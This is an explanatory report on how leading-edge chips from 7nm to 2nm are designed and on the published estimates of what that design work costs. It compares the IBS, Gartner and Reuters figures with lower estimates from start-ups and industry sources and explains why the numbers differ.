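# Engineering effort and cost of designing leading-edge chips, from 7nm to 2nm

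## How a large chip is designed and what counts as design cost

Chip design is the engineering work of turning a description of what an integrated circuit should do into a layout that a factory can print on silicon. Many of the largest design projects are for two kinds of chip. A system-on-chip (SoC), the kind used in phones, combines processors, memory, interfaces and other functions on one die, the piece of silicon inside the package. An accelerator specializes in one kind of computation, now mostly training and running AI models.

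Most companies that design such chips own no factory. They send the layout to a foundry, a contract manufacturer such as TSMC, which makes the chip on a particular process node. A node is a generation of manufacturing technology with a name like 7nm, 5nm, 3nm or 2nm. These names no longer measure a length on the chip. In Semiconductor Engineering's 2016 article *10nm Versus 7nm*, Mark Bohr of Intel predicted that what rivals called 7nm would be about as dense as Intel's 10nm.

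A large chip has too many parts to draw by hand. AMD's MI455X accelerator, for example, has 320 billion transistors on 12 logic dies (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, *The EDA Primer*, 2026). Engineers instead use electronic design automation (EDA) software to design and check chips. They describe a chip's behavior at a high level, and the software translates that description in stages into gates, wires and finally shapes.

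### From specification to tape-out

Product planners start a project by setting targets for the chip's performance, power consumption, silicon area and launch date, and program managers work out which blocks the company's other teams can finish in time. Once management approves the project, architects decide how many processor cores or matrix units the chip needs, how large its caches are and how much traffic its internal network must carry. They simulate many combinations before choosing one, and they give every block an area on a rough floor plan. According to *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (2026), the resulting specification typically consists of text documents, slides and notes, and is followed by a first model of the system in a language such as C++ or MATLAB. Engineers at later stages have to interpret these documents, so an ambiguity in them can cause a bug that appears a year later.

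RTL (register-transfer level) designers turn the specification into code, almost always in SystemVerilog. The code describes what the chip's logic does on each clock cycle and how data moves between registers, the small memory elements that hold a value from one cycle to the next. Unlike ordinary programmers, RTL designers must ensure that the slowest chain of logic between two registers, called the critical path, finishes within one clock cycle, which lasts 0.2 nanoseconds at 5 GHz.

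Designers write only part of this code from scratch. Wong and colleagues put custom in-house logic at 20 to 30% of the RTL in most modern SoCs. The rest is IP blocks, ready-made parts that the company reuses from an earlier chip or licenses from a supplier such as Arm. Licensing a standard high-speed interface costs a fraction of what a dedicated team would, but the buyer's engineers still have to fit the block into the chip and check that it works there.

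Functional verification checks, before manufacture, that the RTL does what the specification says. It overlaps with the coding and continues well after it. Verification engineers usually outnumber those in any other single role at a chip design company. They build a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to the design and compares the outputs with the expected results. They mainly use simulation, in which software executes the RTL cycle by cycle. Engineers write some of the tests by hand. In constrained-random testing, they instead specify rules for legal inputs, such as valid addresses and packet formats, and a tool generates millions of combinations within those rules. This finds corner cases that nobody thought to test.

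In formal proof, the engineer states a property, such as that a handshake signal never stays on for more than three cycles. The tool then either proves mathematically that the property holds for every possible input and state or produces a counterexample. Zheng, Imperial and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification*, point out that simulation may never reach the rare state that exposes a bug, while large designs have too many possible states for formal tools to handle. In practice, teams prove critical properties on selected blocks and simulate the whole chip.

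In emulation, engineers load the RTL onto large arrays of reprogrammable chips, which run it at around 50 MHz, about a thousand times faster than software simulation. At those speeds, one second of a 2 GHz chip's operation takes 40 seconds to emulate and about 11 hours to simulate. A team can therefore start an operating system on an emulator, which is hardly practical in a simulator.

The team decides when to stop verifying partly by judgment. Coverage metrics record which lines of code, branches, states and planned scenarios the tests have exercised, but Zheng and colleagues note that no single metric can establish that verification is complete. According to Wong and colleagues, the first 90% of the test cases go quickly, and the rest can take weeks of targeted test-writing. Each bug goes back to the RTL designers, or to the architects if the fault is in the specification, and each fix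 requires running tests again. A full round on a complex SoC involves tens of thousands of tests and can take thousands of processor-core hours. When the team has met its coverage goals and no serious bug remains open, it declares an RTL freeze. Later changes require a formal change order and fresh verification.

Firmware, drivers and operating-system support have to be largely ready when the first silicon arrives, so software engineers start work on emulators and prototypes, often while the physical design is still under way. Running this software also tests the hardware, because a driver that fails on the emulator may expose a fault in the RTL.

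The next step, logic synthesis, is mostly automatic. A tool translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. It picks each gate from a library specific to the foundry's process, and at 2nm such a library holds tens of thousands of variants. A separate program then proves that the netlist and the RTL compute the same thing.

Physical design engineers turn the netlist into a layout of gates and wires that meets limits on timing, power and manufacturability. They divide up the die, plan the power grid, run the tools that place the gates and route the wires, distribute the clock signal and insert structures for factory testing. Much of the difficulty comes from the wires, which at advanced nodes delay signals more than the gates do. A path that looked fast enough in the RTL may therefore be too slow once the tools have placed its gates far apart. The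 tools can often fix this by adding buffers or swapping in stronger gates. If they can't, the engineers move blocks around or ask the RTL designers to restructure the logic.

Engineers call the final checks signoff. One check compares every shape with the foundry's design rules, which fill a manual of more than 1,000 pages at advanced nodes. Another confirms that the layout matches the circuit in the netlist exactly. Timing analysis adds up the delays on every path for fast and slow silicon, high and low voltage, and high and low temperature. Power analysis looks for places where the supply voltage sags. If a check fails, engineers repair the layout and sometimes the logic. Once everything passes, the company sends the file of shapes to the foundry, a step called tape-out.

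The design stages overlap heavily, and Wong and colleagues count dozens of feedback loops running at once in a modern SoC program. ITRS's *Design* (2001), the design chapter of an industry forecast, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, already advised teams to avoid iteration between levels because each pass adds the cost of translating the design again. It also recommended using rules at a higher level to prevent electrical faults, because prevention there is cheaper than repair. A late change to the RTL is likewise expensive because the company pays for the edit and then for repeating verification, synthesis, layout and signoff on whatever the edit touched.

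### What a design bill may contain

Design cost is the one-time cost of developing a chip, as opposed to the cost of making each unit. Engineers call it non-recurring engineering, or NRE. *Mozart* (2025), a paper on assembling specialized chips from smaller dies, gives the usual relation between the two:

cost per chip = manufacturing cost per chip + NRE ÷ number of chips made

An NRE of $100 million adds $1,000 to the cost of each chip in a run of 100,000, and $10 in a run of 10 million. Sales volume therefore determines whether a given design cost is affordable, but it doesn't affect the NRE itself, which depends on what the company had to buy and whom it had to pay.

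The most obvious design cost is salaries, along with the benefits and other overhead that an employer pays. EDA licenses are another cost, but they are hard to assign to a single chip. Vendors sell them as seats, tokens and company-wide agreements, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, and a company with a company-wide agreement has to choose how to divide the cost among its projects. Servers and emulators are also hard to assign because they outlast the project they were first used for. IP licenses are easier to trace to a single chip. Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Moonwalk*, a cost model for data-center accelerators, priced the circuit that drives an external memory interface at $750,000 for a 16nm chip in late 2016, and added the labor of validating third-party blocks.

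The foundry's process also requires a mask set, the collection of stencils that print one particular design on wafers. According to SemiAnalysis, leading-edge chips need more than 60 layers of printing, each with its own mask. The set costs tens of millions of dollars at advanced nodes, and its price depends mainly on the process and hardly at all on how much work went into the design. In Khazraee and colleagues' model, masks make up 88% of the one-time cost of a 16nm Bitcoin miner, which repeats one small circuit many times, and 56% for a video chip on the same node, which needs more labor and more licensed IP.

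Prototype wafers, packages and test boards are smaller expenses, but a company may have to pay for them, and for masks, more than once because the first version of a chip rarely goes into production. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents on custom-chip projects reported first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version could go into production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Some repairs change only the wiring layers and need only a few new masks, but a major revision usually requires a full set and another round of design and verification. A design cost figure that stops at the first tape-out excludes the cost of these repairs and revisions.

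Software is the remaining item, and its cost depends the most on what is counted. The firmware a chip needs to start is clearly part of its development. Compilers, libraries and drivers for an AI accelerator serve several generations of chips, and a company could book them under the chip, the product or a separate software budget.

Published definitions of design cost differ in what they include. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for chips built from several dies, includes software, IP, design, verification and masks. *ChipletPart* (2025), which covers the same kind of chip, lists verification, physical design and software license fees. It doesn't mention masks, but its list ends in "etc.", which could include them. *Mozart* uses a broader definition than either, including validation hardware, prototypes and adaptation of the software stack. *CATCH* (2025) divides design work into a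 front end (system definition, code and testing) and a back end (physical design with its tools). It applies different cost rates to logic, memory and analog circuits because a script can generate most of a memory, while logic needs a designer's attention.

The definition of design cost also changes within a single series. In 2001 ITRS counted designers and their tools. By 2013 its model had separate curves for hardware and software design, and Kahng, Lee and Li, in *Measuring Progress and Value of IC Implementation Technology*, also list servers as part of the model. Khazraee and colleagues exclude wafers from NRE because the cost of silicon is counted in each chip sold, whereas AnySilicon, a site that markets chip design services, includes engineering wafers. Both choices make sense because the wafers that engineers use up in debugging never reach a customer.

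Three worked cases show how much a chip's design cost depends on what is counted. The smallest is a teaching example from the University of Cambridge, with ten hardware engineers for six months, 20 software engineers for a year and one 45nm mask set. Its printed total is $8.125 million, but the items add up to $8.25 million. The second is a 16nm deep-learning accelerator in Khazraee and colleagues' model. The third is the analyst firm Gartner's estimate for a 10nm chip, which Semiconductor Engineering reported as $120 million plus 60% for embedded software.

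| Project | Narrower count | Wider count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45nm teaching example (University of Cambridge) | $1.25 million: hardware engineers only | $8.25 million: adds software engineers and masks | 6.6 |
| 16nm accelerator (Khazraee and colleagues) | $2.9 million: everything except masks | $8.6 million: adds masks | 3.0 |
| 10nm chip, Gartner (Semiconductor Engineering) | $120 million: without embedded software | $192 million: adds embedded software | 1.6 |

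Different definitions of design cost do not explain every gap between published figures. *Chiplet Cloud* (2023) extended the *Moonwalk* model to a 7nm accelerator for language models and estimated a cost of about $35 million, far below the usual industry estimates for that node. That total includes masks, tools, IP, packaging, labor and even the design of the server. For it to be so low, it must assume a small amount of engineering work, which is measured in person-years.

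### Converting headcount, person-years and dollars

A person-year is one engineer working for one year; older sources write man-year or engineer-year. A project's person-years equal its average headcount multiplied by its length in years. Using peak headcount instead, the number people tend to remember, gives only an upper limit.

A hypothetical design team averages 20 people in the first half-year, while architects work on the specification, then 60, 140, 200, 160 and 80 in the next five half-years. These averages add up to 660, and each covers half a year, so the project takes 330 person-years. Multiplying the peak of 200 people by the three-year duration would give 600. At an assumed $400,000 per person-year for salary, overhead and tools, the work costs $132 million, while the estimate based on peak staffing would be $240 million. Masks, IP licenses and prototypes are extra. The rate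 already includes EDA licenses, which are easy to count twice by mistake.

The cost per person-year is uncertain. For San Diego in late 2016, Khazraee and colleagues assumed salaries of $115,000 for an RTL engineer and $95,000 for a physical designer, plus 65% for overhead, which comes to about $190,000 and $157,000. Software licenses add $4,000 a month for the RTL engineer and $20,000 a month for the physical designer. This raises the annual totals to about $238,000 and $397,000, and licenses make up more than half of the second figure.

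ITRS assumed a much higher labor cost. Its model put salary and overhead at $181,568 per engineer in 1990, growing by 5% a year, and tools at $99,301, growing by 3.9%. For 2001, this gives roughly $311,000 and $151,000, or $462,000 together. At the same growth rate, salary and overhead would have reached about $646,000 in 2016, excluding tools, which is over three times the figure in *Moonwalk*. Carrying an old rate forward in this way can double or triple a cost estimate for the same hours of work.

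Converting dollars back into people is harder still. A labor and tool budget of $132 million covers 528 person-years at $250,000 each, or 264 at $500,000. Peak team size also depends on how staffing changes over the project. A team that works 330 person-years over three years averages 110 people. Its peak would be 110 if everyone stayed from start to finish, and 220 if the team grew at a steady rate from zero and then shrank at a steady rate back to zero.

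Gartner estimated that a mid-range 7nm SoC takes 500 person-years and $271 million to design, or $542,000 per person-year, according to Semiconductor Engineering. The article equates this effort to 50 engineers working for ten years, though on that schedule the chip would be obsolete before tape-out. A team averaging 200 people would need two and a half years, and would peak at around 360 people if it grew and shrank like the team above. At *Moonwalk*'s rate for a physical designer with tools, 500 person-years cost $198 million. The other $73 million would have to come from more expensive engineers or from items such as masks, IP and prototypes.

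## The estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars per chip

The high published estimates of what a leading-edge chip costs to design come mainly from Gartner, unnamed industry sources who spoke to Reuters, and International Business Strategies (IBS), a consulting firm headed by Handel Jones. Gartner estimated $271 million for a 7nm SoC, while IBS has estimated $542 million for a 5nm chip and $725 million for a 2nm chip. Consultants, a trade association, chip companies and journalists have repeated the IBS numbers, often in slightly different versions, which makes them look like independent estimates.

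### Where the figures come from

Gartner's estimate is the oldest. Semiconductor Engineering published it in 2016, two years before TSMC planned to ship its first 7nm chips, so it was a forecast. The article also gives Gartner's averages for two nodes then in production, $30 million at 28nm and $80 million at 14nm.

The best-known IBS series dates from 2018. ALLPCB, a circuit-board supplier's site, dates the 5nm figure of $542.2 million to that year. *As Chip Design Costs Skyrocket, 3nm Process Node Is in Jeopardy* (2018) puts costs at roughly $100 million at 16nm, three times that at 7nm, and five times the 7nm cost by 3nm, which would be about $1.5 billion. Semiconductor Engineering gave the same figure as the upper limit for a complex chip in a special report on 3nm.

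Palma, Varadarajan and colleagues (2022) reprinted the series from 65nm to 5nm in *The Growing Challenge of Semiconductor Design Leadership*, a report by the Boston Consulting Group and the US Semiconductor Industry Association. They label each column with the year the node entered volume production, so the 5nm estimate appears under 2020, although IBS made it in 2018. They use the rise, more than 18-fold from 65nm to 5nm, to argue for public support of chip design, including a tax incentive worth $15 billion to $20 billion.

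McKinsey's 2020 article *Semiconductor design and manufacturing* gives $175 million for 10nm, $300 million for 7nm and $540 million for 5nm. The IBS figures are $174 million, $298 million and $542 million. McKinsey seems to have rounded these, so its article doesn't independently confirm them.

Newer versions of the series appeared in Semiconductor Engineering's *Making Chips At 3nm And Beyond* in 2020 and in ETNews, a Korean technology newspaper, in 2022. Late in 2022, VBsemi's *Cost Allocation in Semiconductor Chip Production*, a post on a component supplier's website, listed figures that executives of the chip company Marvell had shown to analysts. Marvell's figures probably came from IBS too, because those for 7nm and 2nm are within $1 million of the IBS estimates that Arm cited in the prospectus for its 2023 share sale, which were $249 million and $725 million.

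The table gives all these versions in millions of dollars. Gartner's 10nm figure includes the 60% that the firm added for embedded software.

| Estimate | Reported by | 28nm | 10nm | 7nm | 5nm | 3nm | 2nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, 2016 | Semiconductor Engineering | 30 | 192 | 271 | – | – | – |
| IBS, 2018 | Palma and colleagues; for 3nm, Semiconductor Engineering | 51 | 174 | 298 | 542 | up to 1,500 | – |
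| IBS, 2020 | Semiconductor Engineering | – | – | 222 | 436 | 650 | – |
| IBS, 2022 | ETNews | about 40 | – | 217 | 416 | 590 | – |
| Marvell, 2022, probably from IBS | VBsemi | 43 | – | 249 | 449 | 581 | 724 |

IBS had lowered its 5nm figure well before Palma and colleagues reprinted the old one in November 2022. But between the ETNews and Marvell versions, IBS's 7nm estimate rose by 15%, while its 3nm estimate fell slightly.

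The best support for the high estimates is that IBS and Gartner roughly agree, with both expecting a 7nm design to cost nearly $300 million. IBS's 2018 figure is 10% above Gartner's at 7nm and about 10% below it at 10nm. The gap is wider at older nodes. IBS's 16nm figure is a third higher than Gartner's 14nm figure, and its 28nm figure is 70% higher than Gartner's. However, the two firms may have asked the same companies, and they priced different chips. Gartner's was a mid-range SoC, and IBS's was larger.

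### What the IBS figure covers

According to Palma and colleagues, the IBS total includes IP qualification, architecture, verification, physical design, software, prototypes and validation. IP qualification means confirming that each ready-made block works as intended on the chosen process. Masks are not listed separately, but the prototype item may include them. Whether it does makes little difference to this estimate, because VBsemi, citing IBS, puts the mask cost at about $15 million at 7nm, which is 6% of the $249 million total.

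Software matters far more, accounting for about $314 million of the 2nm figure according to Shilov's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. Without software, the same chip would cost about $411 million. IBS has not disclosed which software it means. Palma and colleagues describe the software side of chip design as firmware, the low-level code that gives instructions directly to the chip. They put the average income of US chip designers at about $170,000 in 2020. With the 65% overhead that Khazraee and colleagues assumed, a programmer on that income would cost $280,500 a year, so $314 million would pay for about 1,120 person-years. That is a lot of work for firmware alone, so the IBS figure probably also includes drivers, compilers and operating-system support.

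The estimates depend most on what they assume about the company designing the chip. Shilov explains that IBS estimates the cost of a fairly large chip designed by a company that owns no IP and has to develop everything from scratch. TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* describes the model the same way and adds that IBS acknowledges nuances behind such figures.

Since custom logic usually makes up only 20 to 30% of the RTL, a company that wrote everything itself would produce three to five times as much new code for a chip of the same size. It would also have to verify that code without earlier products in which customers had already exposed the bugs. The cost of the whole project wouldn't rise by the same factor, because the layout, the masks and much of the software are needed in either case, but the assumption could still add hundreds of millions of dollars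 to the estimate. Shilov notes that the model also assumes traditional design methods, without AI-based tools.

ETNews says that the IBS figures are maximum costs and that actual spending may differ. Others often repeat the numbers without that qualification. McKinsey, for instance, writes that designing a 5nm chip costs about $540 million, as if this were the typical cost. The figures also don't represent chip design in general. Hammerschmidt, in *Cost of designing an SoC creeps up*, reports a forecast by the research firm Semico that the average design cost for SoCs across all nodes would reach $5.3 million by 2023, about 1% of the IBS figure for 5nm.

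IBS has not disclosed the inputs needed to reproduce its totals, including the chip's area and transistor count, the number of engineers and their pay, and how many failed versions the budget allows for. Without them, outsiders can't tell how much of the increase from $298 million at 7nm to $542 million at 5nm comes from the harder process and how much from a bigger chip.

It isn't clear how IBS arrives at the numbers. ETNews calls them a survey, but a hypothetical model, perhaps informed by interviews, seems more likely, because a survey would have trouble finding companies that fit the description. Arm states in an account of its business that no company has successfully designed a modern CPU from scratch in the past decade, though it has an interest in saying so, since it sells the processor designs that spare its customers this work.

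### What Gartner's person-years imply

Gartner's estimates are easier to examine because the firm estimated labor as well as cost. It estimated 500 person-years for a mid-range 7nm SoC, 300 at 10nm, 200 at 14nm and 100 at 28nm. Dividing each cost by the corresponding labor estimate gives the following costs per person-year.

| Node | Person-years | Design cost | Cost per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
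| 28nm | 100 | $30 million | $300,000 |
| 14nm | 200 | $80 million | $400,000 |
| 10nm, without embedded software | 300 | $120 million | $400,000 |
| 10nm, with embedded software | 300 | $192 million | $640,000 |
| 7nm | 500 | $271 million | $542,000 |

From 28nm to 7nm, the effort rises fivefold and the cost ninefold, so the cost per person-year rises by about 80%. Salaries can't explain much of this, because an engineer's pay depends little on the node. Most of the increase must come from other expenses, such as EDA licenses, servers, IP blocks and masks.

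A change in definition may also contribute. Semiconductor Engineering calls the $271 million a total, which suggests that it includes embedded software, which the $120 million for 10nm leaves out. If software adds 60% at 7nm too, the hardware alone would cost about $169 million, or $339,000 per person-year. That is less than the $400,000 at 10nm, which would be odd for a more demanding process. If the $271 million excludes software, the total would be about $434 million.

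A rough breakdown shows what the $542,000 per person-year has to contain beyond salary:

- **Pay and overhead:** at $280,500 per engineer, 500 person-years cost $140 million. This leaves $131 million, or about $260,000 per person-year, for everything else.
- **EDA licenses:** the rates that Khazraee and colleagues used come to $48,000 a year for an RTL engineer and $240,000 for a physical designer. If one engineer in four is a physical designer and the others need only the cheaper tools, licenses add $48 million.
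- **Masks:** one 7nm set adds $15 million at the price that VBsemi attributes to IBS.
- **The remainder:** about $68 million is left for licensed IP, servers, emulators, prototypes and a possible second mask set.

Each of these sums is plausible for a large hardware project, but $68 million is too little to also cover embedded software, which would cost about $102 million at Gartner's ratio. Either the $271 million excludes software, or the 500 person-years already include the programmers' work.

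Where the engineers work could also change the result. Palma and colleagues estimate that about 40% of design engineers at US-headquartered companies work abroad, often for lower pay. A project staffed this way would cost less than Gartner's total or leave more of it for tools and IP.

Gartner's 500 person-years also extend past tape-out to production, so they may include the work of testing the first chips and correcting the design, which could be a substantial part of the total.

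### The Reuters figure for an AI chip

More recent figures come from a February 2025 Reuters report, carried by Republic World (2025), on the chip that OpenAI was designing with Broadcom. Industry sources with knowledge of chip design budgets said that a new design for an ambitious, large-scale program could cost $500 million for a single version, and that the necessary software and peripherals could double that sum.

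The number came up again in April 2026, when Reuters' *Exclusive-Anthropic weighs building it own AI chips, sources say* (2026) reported that Anthropic was considering building its own chips but had not settled on a design or put together a dedicated team. NDTV's *Anthropic Exploring Possibility Of Designing Its Own AI chips*, a version of the same story, cites industry sources who put the cost of designing an advanced AI chip at roughly half a billion dollars. It attributes the cost to employing skilled engineers and making sure that the manufacturing process has no defects.

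The Reuters estimate is higher than the IBS estimate for a 2nm chip when both cover similar items. Without software, the Reuters figure is $500 million and the IBS figure is $411 million. With software, they are about $1 billion and $725 million, although the Reuters total also includes peripherals.

People who know actual budgets are in principle a better source than a model of an imaginary company, but these people are anonymous, their figure is round, and neither story ties it to a particular node or lists what it covers. The $500 million in the 2025 report is an estimate for an ambitious program on the scale of Google's or Amazon's. The report describes OpenAI's team of 40 as smaller than those efforts and doesn't present the figure as the cost of OpenAI's own chip.

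### Why a new entrant might pay this much

The IBS total looks less extreme when converted into people. At Gartner's rate of $542,000 per person-year, $725 million pays for about 1,340 person-years, or an average of about 450 people for three years. That would have to include everyone who works on the chip and its software, including contractors. Palma and colleagues write that large chip designs can occupy hundreds of engineers for years, so a company that starts with neither IP nor software might well need a team of this size.

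Arm's staffing gives some idea of the effort behind the IP that such a company lacks. In March 2023, Arm had 5,963 full-time employees, and about 80% of them, nearly 4,800, worked on research, design and technical innovation. Arm can recover the cost of a processor by charging each of many licensees a portion of it, but a company that developed a comparable processor for one chip would bear the entire cost itself.

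A newcomer can license IP instead, but on poor terms. A small Korean chip company told ETNews that a few foreign suppliers control the IP available for 3nm and that their prices are not negotiable. In 2022, ETNews considered only Samsung, Qualcomm, Apple, Nvidia and AMD able to design 3nm chips, and these companies are large enough to bargain. EDA licenses also cost more as the design team grows, and ETNews reports an industry view that a 5nm chip takes more than 100 people.

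Chip designers are hard to find. Palma and colleagues expect about 3,300 graduates a year to enter chip design in the United States between 2021 and 2030, and about 2,650 engineers a year to leave, for a net gain of about 650 a year. One new project with 200 designers would absorb nearly a third of that gain. It would mostly need experienced engineers, whom it would have to hire away from established companies, so an average salary may understate what an entrant has to pay.

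Prototypes and mistakes add to the cost. Companies can split the expense of a prototype by sharing a test wafer. ETNews puts the price of a place on one at 2 billion to 4 billion won (about $1.6 million to $3.3 million at the exchange rate the newspaper used) for the most advanced process, including IP. This is a small part of a $590 million budget but a serious expense for a startup. A failed first version of the full chip would cost far more.

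These arguments apply best to a company that wants a large chip and can license little of the design. Shilov points out that most startups design much smaller chips and license whatever they can, so they only have to design and verify the parts that set their product apart. ETNews gives the examples of FuriosaAI and Rebellions, Korean startups that were developing chips on processes between 14nm and 5nm. Each had raised tens of billions of won, or somewhere between $8 million and $80 million. Even the upper end is less than a fifth of the $416 million that the same article gives for a 5nm design, although ETNews adds that both companies would need to raise more for their next generation of chips.

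## The argument that these estimates are too high

Some companies have designed leading-edge chips for far less than IBS and Gartner estimate. In mid-2022, SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* described several start-ups that had worked with the firm and had built chips on TSMC's 7nm process for $50 million to $75 million each, including all software, design and tape-out costs. IBS's figures from that year are three to five times as high, at $217 million to $249 million. SemiAnalysis calls the usual chart of design costs, which it attributes to McKinsey and the research firm IDC, incorrect.

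SemiAnalysis doesn't name the start-ups or give the size of their chips, and it warns that costs vary wildly with the type of chip, so the range gives only a rough idea of the effort involved. Subtracting $10 million to $15 million for a mask set leaves $35 million to $65 million. At $400,000 per person-year for pay, overhead and tools, that covers about 90 to 160 person-years, or 30 to 55 people for three years, and fewer once the company has paid for IP and prototypes. Gartner assumed 500 person-years for a mid-range 7nm SoC. The two sides therefore disagree much more about how much work a 7nm chip takes than about what an engineer costs.

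People in the industry have also given lower figures than IBS for larger chips. A 2018 press report, *TSMC to start 5nm production with full EUV in April 2019*, cites a source who put a complete 5nm design at $200 million to $250 million, including labor and licensing, compared with IBS's estimate of $542 million that year.

In a 2022 forum thread, Hanson's *With Shrink Ending, What's Next?*, one anonymous participant accused Gartner and IBS of exaggerating costs to sell reports. That participant estimated that a 7nm SoC costs $100 million for a firm that designs chips under contract, $200 million for a company that sells its own chips, and $300 million for a company like Apple or Google that puts them in its own products. These estimates average $200 million, only 8% below IBS's lower figure for 7nm in 2022. Another anonymous participant, who had worked on leading-edge custom chips for many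 years, said that chips at advanced nodes cost at least $50 million, commonly $100 million or more, and up to $500 million if they are complex. Neither participant thinks the start-ups' costs are typical.

### The estimates that came down

The critics' best evidence is that IBS has greatly overestimated costs before. In 2014, when 16/14nm was the leading edge, Semiconductor Engineering's *How Much Will That Chip Cost?* printed an IBS chart that projected costs of up to $300 million for a new SoC. The article put actual costs generally between $20 million and $50 million, provided the company had plenty of IP to reuse. Steve Carlson of Cadence, an EDA vendor, said that developing a product from scratch can be hugely expensive, but that most companies already have IP, software and infrastructure.

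The estimates later fell sharply. *What Does Advanced-Process Chip Design Cost?* (Adrian, 2025), an article on ALLPCB's site, reports that the figure for 16/14nm fell from about $310 million to $106 million, a cut of 66%, and the figure for 28nm from about $85 million to $51 million, a cut of 40%. Adrian doesn't date the cuts, but the IBS chart in *As Chip Design Costs Skyrocket, 3nm Process Node Is in Jeopardy* already showed roughly $100 million at 16nm in June 2018, so IBS must have made the 16/14nm cut within about four years.

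In 2013, IBS's rival Semico projected that design costs would rise 48% from 28nm to 20nm and another 31% at 14nm, according to CDRinfo's *28nm SoC Development Costs Doubled From The 40nm Node* (2013). Together, these increases make a 14nm design 1.9 times as expensive as a 28nm one. That is closer to the ratio of 2.1 in IBS's revised figures than the 3.6 in its original figures.

IBS also underestimated demand for a later node. In *Semiconductor Industry from 2015 to 2025*, Jones did not expect smartphones to use 5nm widely unless wafers became much cheaper. Apple was using a 5nm-class process for its phone processors by 2021.

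In the 2014 comparison, IBS's original estimate of $310 million was 6 to 16 times the cost of the real projects. Its revised estimate of $106 million is still 2 to 5 times their cost. IP reuse could explain much of the remaining gap, because IBS estimates the cost of a design that starts from nothing. The reduction in IBS's estimate is harder to interpret. The original forecast may have been too pessimistic, the work may have become cheaper as the node matured, or IBS may have started pricing a smaller chip.

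### Whether the newer figures will fall as far

The table applies the earlier cuts to the estimates for newer nodes, in millions of dollars. The last column gives the IBS and Marvell figures from 2022.

| Node | Earlier IBS estimate | After a 40% cut, as at 28nm | After a 66% cut, as at 16/14nm | Figures from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7nm | 298 (2018) | 179 | 102 | 217–249 |
| 5nm | 542 (2018) | 325 | 185 | 416–449 |
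| 3nm | 650 (2020) | 390 | 222 | 581–590 |
| 2nm | 725 (2023) | 435 | 248 | – |

A proportional cut would bring a 2nm design down to about $250 million, but the estimates for 7nm and 5nm have not fallen that much. By 2022, 7nm had been in production for about four years, roughly as long as 16/14nm had been in 2018, and its estimate had fallen by only 16 to 27%. A similar reduction would put a 2nm design at $530 million to $605 million.

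A modest reduction in the 2nm estimate also seems more likely than another cut as large as the one at 16/14nm. IBS's 2022 figures for 7nm are three to five times the start-ups' costs, close to the gap that remained at 16/14nm after IBS cut its estimate. If IP reuse and smaller chips explain the gap at both nodes, the 7nm figure doesn't need to fall by another two-thirds to be consistent with what the start-ups spent.

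The 2nm figure hasn't changed so far. TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025) repeated the $725 million, citing supply-chain sources in the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times. Synopsys (2026), which sells design software and IP, used IBS's analysis to put the cost of a single advanced AI chip at $500 million to $875 million. It said typical designs take two or three tape-outs, which brings the cost of design and fabrication to between $1 billion and $2.5 billion before the first chip ships.

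Those totals are close to two times $500 million and three times $875 million, so Synopsys seems to have counted the full design cost again for each tape-out. The totals are probably too high, because the chip designer keeps its architecture, its testbenches and most of its RTL for a second tape-out, though it does need new masks and another round of verification and layout work.

### Why some designs cost so little

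The simplest way to reduce design work is to reuse one unit many times, which makes a chip's transistor count a poor guide to its design cost. Adrian points out that many AI chips consist largely of copies of one small unit that multiplies and adds numbers. Engineers can write the RTL for that unit, verify it and lay it out once, then place it thousands of times. They still have to check the network that connects the copies, the memory system and the power distribution, but they have far fewer combinations of different parts to test. A reader commenting on the SemiAnalysis article writes that Intel's Sapphire Rapids server processor is harder to verify than Nvidia's A100 accelerator because it has many more kinds of specialized unit.

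Licensed and reused IP saves work on the parts that differ. John Koeter of Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering in 2014 that designing a new chip from scratch at 65nm to 40nm cost roughly $40 million to $50 million. The more expensive reuse-based projects at 16/14nm, several generations later, cost as much, so reuse had offset most or all of the extra cost of the newer process.

Companies can also reuse an entire chip. Kurt Shuler of Arteris, which sells the internal networks that connect a chip's blocks, said in the same article that the most successful companies have one base design and make variants of it for other business units. Suppose a company spends $200 million on a base design and $30 million on each of four variants. The five chips cost $320 million, an average of $64 million each. Looking only at the base design or only at one variant would give a misleading idea of what a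 chip costs to design.

Reusing software can save even more, because software makes up 43% of IBS's 2nm total. A chip built around Arm or RISC-V processor cores can use existing operating systems and compilers. An accelerator with a new instruction set saves less, because its makers must at least write a compiler that translates AI models into those instructions.

Start-ups can save money by waiting, too. The first customers on a node work with design rules and cell libraries that the foundry is still changing, and each change can force them to redo part of the layout. The experienced designer in Hanson's thread said that companies making simpler chips usually move to a node a year or so after Apple and similar companies, when costs have dropped and the libraries are more mature. Advanced packaging also lets a company move only part of its product to the new node and keep analog circuits,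 which gain little from smaller transistors, on a separate die made with an older process.

Finally, a small company can pay a contractor to do the physical design. A start-up with one chip needs a large layout team for perhaps only a year, while a contractor can move the same engineers and their expensive software licenses from one customer to the next. New companies are still entering this market. Shilov (2026), in *New semiconductor firm breaks cover, backed by $43 million in early-stage funding*, reports on TYLsemi, which aims to offer affordable custom chips to small companies.

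These savings all apply more to an accelerator with one repeated unit than to a phone SoC, which combines many different functions and is often among the first chips on a new process. In *An Introduction to Semiconductor Economics*, Olofsson (2014) estimated that the total development cost of Apple's phone processors very likely exceeded $1 billion. Olofsson's company, Adapteva, had developed its relatively simple Epiphany chips for less than $3 million.

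### What the number of completed designs shows

Hutcheson, of the research firm TechInsights, makes a different argument in *Design Costs too high?*, pointing out that people have predicted since the 1970s that rising costs would destroy the chip industry. They first worried when the price of a factory approached $10 million. Many single machines in a factory now cost more than that, and chipmakers still wait in line to buy them. TechInsights' data also show that the number of completed designs at the three most advanced nodes grew in 2022, when it should have fallen if design costs were keeping companies from developing advanced chips.

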